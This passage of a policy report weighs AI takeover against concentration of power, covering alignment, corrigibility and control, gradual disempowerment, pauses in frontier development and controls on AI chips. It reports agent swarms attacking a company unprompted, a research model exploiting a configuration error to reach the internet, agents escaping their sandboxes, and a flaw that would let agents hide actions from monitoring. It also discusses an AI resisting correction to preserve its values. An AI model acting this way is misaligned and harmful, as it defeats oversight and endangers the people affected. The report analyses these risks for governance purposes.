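Herd then argues that most people have more empathy than cruelty, and that circumstances change people's character over time. He thinks power has corrupted people because they had to compete for it and could lose it, along with their lives. In his view, a ruler who was safe for centuries, heard criticism and had an honest adviser would slowly become a better person. He puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90% to 99%, and the chance of very bad ones at 1% to 10%.

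Even with those odds, the result depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. Suppose a good ruler's future is worth 0.2, the same as shared rule in the invented example, and a sadist's future is worth −1, as bad as the best feasible future is good. Rule by a few is then worth about 0.19 if the chance of a sadist is 1%, and 0.08 if it is 10%, which is just under the 0.085 at which the centralising measure broke even.

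One commenter replied to Herd that he had only shown that powerful people hurt others whenever they gain something from it. Nearly everyone is sometimes tempted to take advantage of others, and good people are the ones who resist. Herd answered that he was describing a world in which rulers have nothing left to gain by exploiting anyone. This seems right about money and labour, but rulers also want admiration, status, sex and victory for their beliefs, and a superintelligence would not provide unlimited amounts of these without affecting other people. Herd's own list of risks includes mind control, demands for adulation and failure to recognise that AI systems can suffer.

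The claim about honest advice is also weaker than it looks, because the ruler has to ask for the advice and keep asking once the answers become unpleasant. Herd thinks that, unlike ordinary self-deception, asking an AI to be gentler is deliberate and the ruler would remember doing it. But he concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, commit further to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may tell the AI to flatter them too. His historical evidence is thin, since he writes that everything he knows about his main example, late Russian serfdom, comes from asking two AI models. No ruler has ever had secure, absolute power, so the cases he discusses are at most indirect evidence for either side.

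Herd mainly compares a single ruler with a world in which many people control AI that can invent weapons and build better AI. He thinks such a world would be unstable, because defenders would need to be able to stop every new kind of attack. Preventing the attacks would require monitoring computers and factories everywhere, which would concentrate power again. If he is right, either the 0.2 that the example gives shared rule is too high or shared rule is much less likely than the example assumes. Herd still regards a single ruler as the least bad practical option, but says it would be safer not to build such AI until people understand it better.

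### How an AI's training changes what its rule is worth

Davidson's argument depends on which parts of an AI's training work. MacAskill distinguishes three main aims in AI safety. **Value-alignment** means the AI wants to do good things. **Corrigibility** means the AI accepts correction from at least some humans, so they can stop it from doing something bad. **Control** means the AI can't do serious harm even if it tries, for example because other AI systems check its actions and report to people who can shut it down.

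All three can make an AI takeover less likely, but only value-alignment does much to improve the future if a takeover happens anyway. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence and leave humans a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it used resources outside the solar system. Its values would also determine whether it filled the rest of space with paperclips, simulations of its enemies in torment, or a civilisation that was strange to us but good. If better values made rule by AI worth 0.10 instead of 0.02 in the invented example, rule by a few would have to be worth more than 0.125 for the centralising measure to help.

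Value-alignment also matters when humans stay in charge. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have moral character with one surrounded by yes-men. An AI with good values could gently push back when its user is being selfish or cruel, which would make it more plausible that a ruler would improve, as Herd hopes.

Corrigibility helps prevent AI takeover but can make a human takeover easier, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey someone planning a coup. A strongly value-aligned AI might refuse such orders, but it might also refuse to let anyone correct its mistakes. MacAskill sees a trade-off here. He would like AI to be unsure what is good and to care about finding out, since an AI with a good method of moral reasoning could correct its errors, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will aim for this. They want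 models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, and the fear of losing control gives them another reason to avoid the riskier approach. One compromise is to make AI obedient in general but train it to refuse unlawful seizures of power, though companies or governments would still decide what counts as unlawful.

### Why the odds of losing control matter so much

Wiblin said in the interview that many of the obvious ways to prevent loss of control make concentration of power worse, and vice versa. So the policies someone favours depend heavily on how likely they think each danger is. He said equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and that discussion had not led them to agree.

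In the model from Surviving and Flourishing, this disagreement can be very large. Suppose that losing control is the only threat to survival and that a centralising measure would halve the chance of it. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, the measure raises S, the probability of survival, from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is worthwhile if the average surviving future loses less than a third of its value. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, S rises only from 0.999 to 0.9995, so the loss must be less than about 0.05%. The first person can therefore accept a loss more than 600 times as large as the second can.

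Part of the gap comes from different ideas of what AI will be. Toner mentioned Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, more like a tool than a new kind of agent. If AI never has aims of its own, nobody needs to fear an AI takeover, but people could still use AI to gain too much power.

The comparison also depends on how concentrated power would be without the measure. Wiblin recalled that people worried about AI in the 2000s mostly expected one system to improve itself very rapidly, using little computing power, so that one project would win whatever anyone did. If that were true, centralising would do little extra harm, because shared rule would hardly be possible anyway. In 2025, he thought people were much less inclined to believe this than they had been fifteen years earlier. Herd still thinks several rivals with comparable AI are unlikely to coexist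 for long, partly because the leader's AI would advise sabotaging the others.

Toner rejected both extremes and said that both risks might be high. She wanted people who think concentrating power is necessary to treat it as a terrible harm and to plan how to spread power out again afterwards. MacAskill lists three arrangements that might slow AI development without producing a single dominant ruler. One country could lead while dividing control among several companies, a coalition of democracies could lead with power balanced among its members, or the whole world could run a joint project. These would reduce the danger of autocracy only if the division of power lasted after much more capable AI arrived.

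### Losing control without a coup

Humans could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced this idea, called gradual disempowerment, in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how AI could become better than human experts in one field after another, while people lose influence over the systems that run society. Eventually, in this account, institutions would no longer serve human interests and nobody could easily reverse the change.

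Humans could lose control to AI without any failure that anyone would notice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this loss as the result of many small decisions to hand work over to AI, many of them sensible. For example, a company that lets AI set its prices may do better than its competitors, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules may save money. Each system could do exactly what its users asked, so making every AI corrigible would not prevent the overall loss of control.

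States could stop needing their citizens in the same way. Governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a future without this dependence to states that live mostly on oil income and have less reason to look after their people. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have shared enough oil money to make many citizens comfortable while giving them little say in politics. Those two countries better illustrate how people could be well off and still have no power.

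*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of outcome. People could remain numerous and prosperous, and officials could keep their formal authority, while humans no longer had any real influence over where civilisation was heading. The paper counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. This report would class the outcome as a failure to survive if control had passed to AI, and as rule by a few if the AI's owners still made the decisions.

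Some critics doubt that people would let themselves slowly lose influence to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of this loss assume AI progress would continue uninterrupted. People might instead go on strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI systems. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to expect less resistance. People can in principle notice that they have lost income or votes, but culture shapes what they want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, they might never feel that they had lost anything worth defending. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the researcher David Duvenaud discussed how property rights might erode and why aligning AI to humanity could become unpopular.

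Gradual disempowerment complicates the choice between centralising and decentralising measures. Competition is one of the main reasons companies and states delegate more to AI, so spreading AI among many rivals could speed up disempowerment even if it prevented a coup. A single authority could decide to keep humans involved, but it would have little need to listen to citizens whose work no longer mattered. Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier, because people who no longer run the army, the economy or the civil service can't stop one by refusing to cooperate.

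## What would a pause in frontier AI development change?

If competition pushes companies and states to hand more and more work to AI, one response is to temporarily stop making AI more capable. People use "pause" for at least four ways of doing this, which differ mainly in who has to agree. One company can stop a training run. Several companies can agree to stop together. A government can impose a moratorium on every company in its territory. The governments that control most of the world's advanced chips can agree to an international halt.

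Much of the debate in 2026 was about a milder idea called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when companies in one country, or in the whole world, develop AI above a given level of capability. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he does not want to halt training. He wants companies to spend enough time aligning and safeguarding each model, and outside evaluators to check that they have.

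### What the extra time is worth

Amodei thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He now thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

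On this view, when a pause happens matters as much as how long it lasts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this idea by assuming that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of guessing what one will be like. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, and then the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, a few months' pause once such a system exists is worth far more than the same pause earlier. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that simple limits on research computing gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

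Both arguments favour waiting, but waiting is risky too. A government that plans to act at the critical moment may change its mind, or may not agree that the moment has come until more dangerous systems already exist. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone run from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people will conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again.

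All of this assumes that AI will soon improve very quickly, which some experts doubt. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months convening governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. The blog Noahpinion said the biggest question in the pacing debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals might suit both the sceptics and those who expect rapid progress. It would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. If the sceptics are right,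 this rule would slow progress very little.

### When one company stops

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

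Such a pause slightly improves humanity's chance of survival, because OpenAI repaired specific weaknesses that a more capable model might have exploited. A rival that kept training gained at most 11 days. But OpenAI chose its own conditions for restarting, and outsiders could check only part of the work. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

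An eleven-day pause is long enough to fix a sandbox but not to solve alignment. If one company paused for a year, its customers, staff and investors could move to its rivals, and the companies most willing to pause are probably the most careful ones. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on a related argument, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that when a safety practice helps a company attract recruits, its rivals feel pressure to copy the practice, and that this pressure is stronger if the company leads the field. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leader also pushes everyone else to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field and that a company can influence its rivals without leading. If so, a careful company would lose some influence by pausing, but not all of it.

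### When companies agree to stop together

An agreement removes much of this disadvantage, since nobody falls behind if everyone stops. Amodei proposed three steps towards one. Companies would first give outside evaluators continuous access to their systems, much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance. After that, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Rivals who agree to limit what they make can break competition law, so Amodei asked for government support, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on the rules.

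Other company leaders liked the idea, at least in general terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

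Musk's version, holding back releases, would look like a pause from outside but do little for survival. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September was a research model, so holding back its release would not have stopped it. Holding back releases also affects who shapes the future, because it widens the gap between what a company's insiders can use and what everyone else can use. Exclusive access to powerful AI is one of the three routes to a coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would narrow that gap, since companies would probably release a model to the public before they could use it in their own research.

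An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Outside evaluators could do this, but Zvi writes that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments everyone trusted could let companies reduce their risks step by step, each matching the others. It also calls such an arrangement very fragile, because one company that stopped cooperating could restart the race.

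### How long can a leader pause alone?

The most common objection to a national moratorium is that a rival will catch up. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead, meaning that its rival needs L months to build what the leader has today. If the leader pauses for P months while the rival continues at its usual speed, the lead shrinks to L − P months. If P is greater than L, the rival is ahead when the pause ends.

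The AI Futures Project expects the United States to keep its lead over China for about a year if it pauses, even though the group puts that lead at about 4 to 8 months. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American companies stopped, China would have less to copy.

If the rival works at a fraction r of its usual speed during the pause, it takes the lead when the pause P lasts longer than L ÷ r, where L is the initial lead. Catching up takes 12 months if the lead is 4 months and r is one third, or if the lead is 8 months and r is two thirds.

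| Lead (L) | Rival's speed during the pause (r) | Longest pause that keeps the lead (L ÷ r) | Who leads after a 6-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 4 months | Rival, by 2 months |
| 8 months | 1 | 8 months | Original leader, by 2 months |
| 4 months | 1/3 | 12 months | Original leader, by 2 months |
| 8 months | 2/3 | 12 months | Original leader, by 4 months |

A leading developer that slows down instead of stopping still loses its lead. Suppose it is 6 months ahead of a rival that works at half speed if the leader stops, at full speed if the leader doesn't slow at all, and proportionally in between. If the leader works at half speed, the rival works at three-quarters speed, so the gap shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and closes in 24 months. The leader makes 12 months of progress in that time, which is 12 months less than it would have made at full speed. Stopping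 completely for 12 months causes the same delay, as does any speed in between. In this model, the size of the lead determines the total delay the leader can take before the rival catches up, and the leader can only choose how to spread that delay over time.

This makes Amodei's "extra year or two" look hard for the United States to achieve alone. The first year would use up its whole lead, and the second would require China to slow down too or the lead to grow. To widen the lead, Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation.

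The model leaves out several things. If China can steal a finished American model soon after its training ends, the real lead is close to zero however fast American companies work. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that pausing while companies improve their security might increase the lead that matters later. Zvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up, in which case losing the lead would do less harm than the table suggests. But a public pause might persuade a rival that the technology is worth a much larger effort, which would raise r. Bostrom lists this among the ways that campaigns for a pause could backfire.

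### Who would enforce a national moratorium?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation. The simplest rule would make companies use all their chips to serve existing models to customers, leaving none for training. Training could later resume under looser rules, such as 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for safety research with published results, and the rest for anything else. The group prefers a more ambitious rule, under which independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that probability at, for example, 1% a month.

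As an example, the group imagines that full-speed AI development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the limit cuts this to 40% without letting China get ahead. The chance of avoiding a takeover would rise from 25% to 60%. By the break-even rule, the limit would be worth it even if the average surviving future lost more than half its value.

The rule that the group thinks best for safety is also the easiest to abuse, because it depends on risk estimates, which are judgements. A government could press the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. A fixed share of computing applies equally to every company, and auditors can measure it, so an official who let a friend cheat would have to ignore their measurements. The rule for safety research would also be harder to abuse. Companies would have to publish their results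 and most of their code, so that regulators wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research. A company that passed off ordinary research as safety research would be paying to help its competitors. Publication would also spread knowledge beyond the few companies that can afford large experiments.

The effects of a pause depend heavily on who is exempt. A ban with an exception for national security would move work from companies to the military, and Bostrom expects this to mean less public oversight, more destructive uses, a higher risk of coups and perhaps worse alignment research. If only the exempt organisation were still training frontier models, the moratorium would centralise development, with much the same benefits and dangers as a single merged project.

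The rules also affect which companies lead when training resumes. If every company has to stop, those with good models can keep selling them while newcomers have nothing to sell, so the pause protects the current leaders. If only the frontier companies have to stop, smaller ones can catch up. That spreads power more widely, but it undoes some of the safety benefit, because companies the rule doesn't cover would build dangerous models.

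### What would an international halt add?

MacAskill makes the most general case for slowing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. In his Forethought essay on practical measures, he argues that a slowdown would delay many hard-to-reverse decisions at once, such as who governs superintelligence and who owns resources in space, and would give people time to understand what is happening. This argument concerns the direction of the future as much as human survival, and it would apply even if AI never tried to escape anyone's control.

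MacAskill sees two obstacles to slowing down: each country might be tempted to speed up while the other slowed, and a law can't easily stop improvements in software. But he thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing would dislike a very fast explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. He also expects spies to notice cheating, which would make this a repeated game, where cooperation is much easier than in a single gamble. Each country could begin with a visible commitment, such as building only a certain number of power stations a year. The United States might even persuade China to let it manage the transition alone, in return for guarantees about Chinese sovereignty and a share of the gains. MacAskill argues that this would be in America's interest too, because 80% of enormous gains is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of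 them and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

The more a country relies on its lead to make a pause possible, the more power it will have afterwards. A longer lead allows a longer pause, so the country has reason to extend it as far as possible through chip controls, secrecy and recruiting foreign talent. MacAskill warns that plans with a single leader carry a strong risk of autocracy for this reason, so the three arrangements he recommends all divide control of the lead.

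The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon, favours an international halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three alternatives. In their preferred scenario, countries build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work), then use it until researchers can show that continuing is safe, which might take decades. In the second scenario, a US national project races to gain control over AI development worldwide. The "light-touch" scenario is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies compete under few rules. In the "threat of sabotage" scenario, countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The table gives their risk ratings for each scenario.

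| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements, and the good ones for the halt seem to be for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They also rate its risk of bad lock-in no lower than the present arrangement's. So they expect a halt to greatly improve the chance of survival but not to clearly improve who holds power. Their rating of the national project matches MacAskill's warning. The project rates best on misuse, because one closed project could keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

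The threat of sabotage would slow AI without any treaty, but only under unusual conditions. Security at the leading projects must keep out terrorists while still letting rival states monitor and damage the projects. This requirement conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice that companies should quickly improve their security during a national pause. A country that followed this advice might make its rivals less able to sabotage its projects and more inclined to strike early.

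### What happens when a halt ends?

A long halt could end with a sudden jump in capabilities. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year (an invented figure), then without a halt the largest training run might also double each year, and people could get some idea from each new model of what the next would be like. After a two-year halt, the first run could be four times as large as the last one before the halt, and it would also use two years of better algorithms. Bostrom expects such an explosive advance to be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no experience with the models in between.

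The AI Futures Project compares idle chips to dry tinder. A rule requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers would keep the chips busy, but companies could switch them back to training when the rule ended, and people would meanwhile keep making models more efficient. The group's plan for an international agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to stop a country from gaining by breaking the agreement and returning its chips to training. MacAskill suggests a milder precaution, that a leading country not pool its companies' chips once an intelligence explosion has begun, because pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest run. Measures like these depend on governments knowing where the chips are.

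Enforcement could also continue after the danger has passed. Bostrom notes that a strong system for policing AI might make the future more totalitarian, and that a short moratorium might become permanent. An inspection agency with access to every large data centre would be very useful to any government that wanted to control its citizens or its rivals. A halt run by several states, none of which could direct the inspectors alone, would be harder to abuse in this way, but responses to cheating would be slower.

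### Is a long pause worth it to people alive now?

A decade's pause would matter little over the next million years, but many people alive today would die before it ended. Bostrom's paper is mostly about people now living. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching increases their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the superintelligence immediately kills everyone. This is true when x is below about 97%.

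Bostrom finds that if safety work reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually between a few months and several years. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if society gives more weight to people who are old, sick or poor. He concludes that it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

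The conclusion depends on whose interests count. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to cover the aim of minimising existential risk too, but left it out because of length. He adds in a footnote that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that measure. Haggstrom calls the paper's position accelerationist and abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he does not share the impatience that older people have in the model.

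Bostrom's calculations also assume that a successful launch benefits everyone. He leaves out how power would be divided, apart from noting that the leading country's citizens might gain more. If a small group controlled the superintelligence and kept the best medicine for itself, most people would not get the 1,400 years of life he assumes, and waiting for better institutions would be worth more to them than his tables suggest.

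### How governments responded in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is close to MIRI's off switch, rather than for a pause.

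Amodei's essay followed in September, and neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed it. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese objection has some basis, since Amodei's plan includes both talks with China and chip controls meant to keep China behind. Those controls make a unilateral American pause safer for Americans, but they also give China a reason to refuse a joint pause.

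Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. These steps do not slow AI development, but they might make a later agreement easier, because countries that already report accidents to each other have a channel for raising suspicions of cheating.

By November, the debate had moved towards legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit the speed of AI development so that AI can't fully take over its own improvement. He still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to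 say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. If he would not, fear of China can't be his main reason for opposing a pause.

### The profile of a pause

A pause probably improves the odds of human survival if it comes when researchers have dangerous systems to study, covers the models that companies use internally, and ends without a sudden jump in capabilities. An OpenAI-style pause of a few days has a small positive effect on survival and almost none on trajectory. An international halt could have the largest survival effect of the four, but it needs the strongest enforcement. An industry agreement that stopped releases but allowed research would be worse than either, because it would leave the risk inside the companies and give their staff a larger advantage over everyone else.

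A pause could make the trajectory better or worse. Extra time could let courts, legislatures and voters prepare, or it could let whoever is exempt gain a lead that nobody can close. Suppose a pause raises the chance that humanity survives in control from 0.75 to 0.80 in the invented example with four outcomes, as the centralising measure did. The gain disappears if the pause also moves about 6 in every 100 surviving futures from shared rule to rule by a few, ignoring the small value that the example gives to rule by AI. A military exemption could cause that shift, as could a unilateral pause long enough to give an autocracy the lead.

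Legislators can guard against some of these dangers by refusing a military exemption, giving the enforcement agency an expiry date, and keeping a national pause shorter than L ÷ r. But they can't control how likely an AI takeover would be without the pause, and the lower that chance is, the less damage a pause can do to the surviving future and still be justified.

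## What does controlling access to AI chips change?

A long pause is hard to trust unless outsiders can check that developers have stopped. Most proposals for checking start with the chips, because they fill warehouses and draw as much electricity as a town, while anyone can copy the code that trains an AI model. People who work on AI policy use "compute" to mean both this hardware and the calculations it performs, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

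### Why chips are easier to control than software

Tim Hwang wrote about the role of compute in AI governance in 2018, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for using compute to govern AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They find compute easier to govern than the other things that go into a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) for four reasons.

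Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place. In 2023, only about 140 data centres in the world were the size of the one Microsoft used to train models like GPT-4. Whoever holds the chips can also keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips can be counted, and their specification sheets list their speed. Very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The American firm Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors that data centres use.

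Controlling AI chips for data centres would leave most computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They also explain why governments shouldn't wait until a model is finished and regulate only its use. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a stolen copy is very hard to find, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it before its release.

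### Reporting and training thresholds

The mildest control is a reporting requirement. Developers must tell a government when they start a very large training run, and cloud companies must check who is renting large numbers of chips. This makes a secret project less likely to cause a catastrophe, whether it is run by a reckless company or by plotters who want their own AI, though reporting alone doesn't stop any project. The agency that collects the reports learns what developers are doing, and its files become a target for theft. The trajectory effect is small unless the agency uses what it learns against companies it dislikes.

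Most reporting rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These thresholds mostly guard against loss of control, since the models most likely to escape control are probably large and general. They protect less against misuse, because specialized models and modifications to existing models can fall below them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200.

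A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 3³) in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Estimates of the real rate vary. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

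| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the result needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

Both studies measured performance on standard image or text tests, so the rate could be different for dangerous abilities. The cost also falls. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assume, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost roughly $520 million in 2024, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP about $19 million. Far more organisations can afford $19 million than $520 million, and chips are getting cheaper as well.

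Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need the most compute. Efficiency gains make it cheaper to match last year's models, but they also let the richest developers get more from their enormous clusters, so a few visible companies should stay at the frontier as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Watching the frontier may be enough if the main danger is an AI more capable than anything people could use to contain it. But it only delays the problem if the danger is a model good enough to help design a pathogen, because the capability needed for that stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls.

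Compute thresholds favour small developers at first, because only the largest companies have to comply. But as ordinary companies train bigger models, a fixed threshold will cover more of them, while some models below it will become dangerous. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to match efficiency gains, but if they divided it by three each year, it would reach 10²³ operations in a little over six years, and they would have to inspect university laboratories.

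### Export controls on chips to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Export controls are meant to keep an authoritarian rival from gaining a military or political advantage through AI. They can also indirectly make loss of control less likely, because a rival that is short of chips takes longer to catch up while the leading country pauses. The extra time improves survival only if the leading country slows down.

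American policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the government began reviewing export applications case by case in January, on several conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government took a 25% tariff.

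Few chips entered China at first, partly because Beijing didn't want its companies to depend on them. In July the official in charge of the controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal". In August China let in the first deliveries, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* includes a Reuters estimate that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

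The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. At the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume for the H100, 10,000 H200s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days and 10²⁶ in about 13 months. The chips in Hong Kong could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under a week if someone could use all of them in one training run.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, but it reversed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters in China or another listed country. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard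 USA, 2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. Those chips would need 14 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ in about six months. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then in three years a company under the limit could match a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority.

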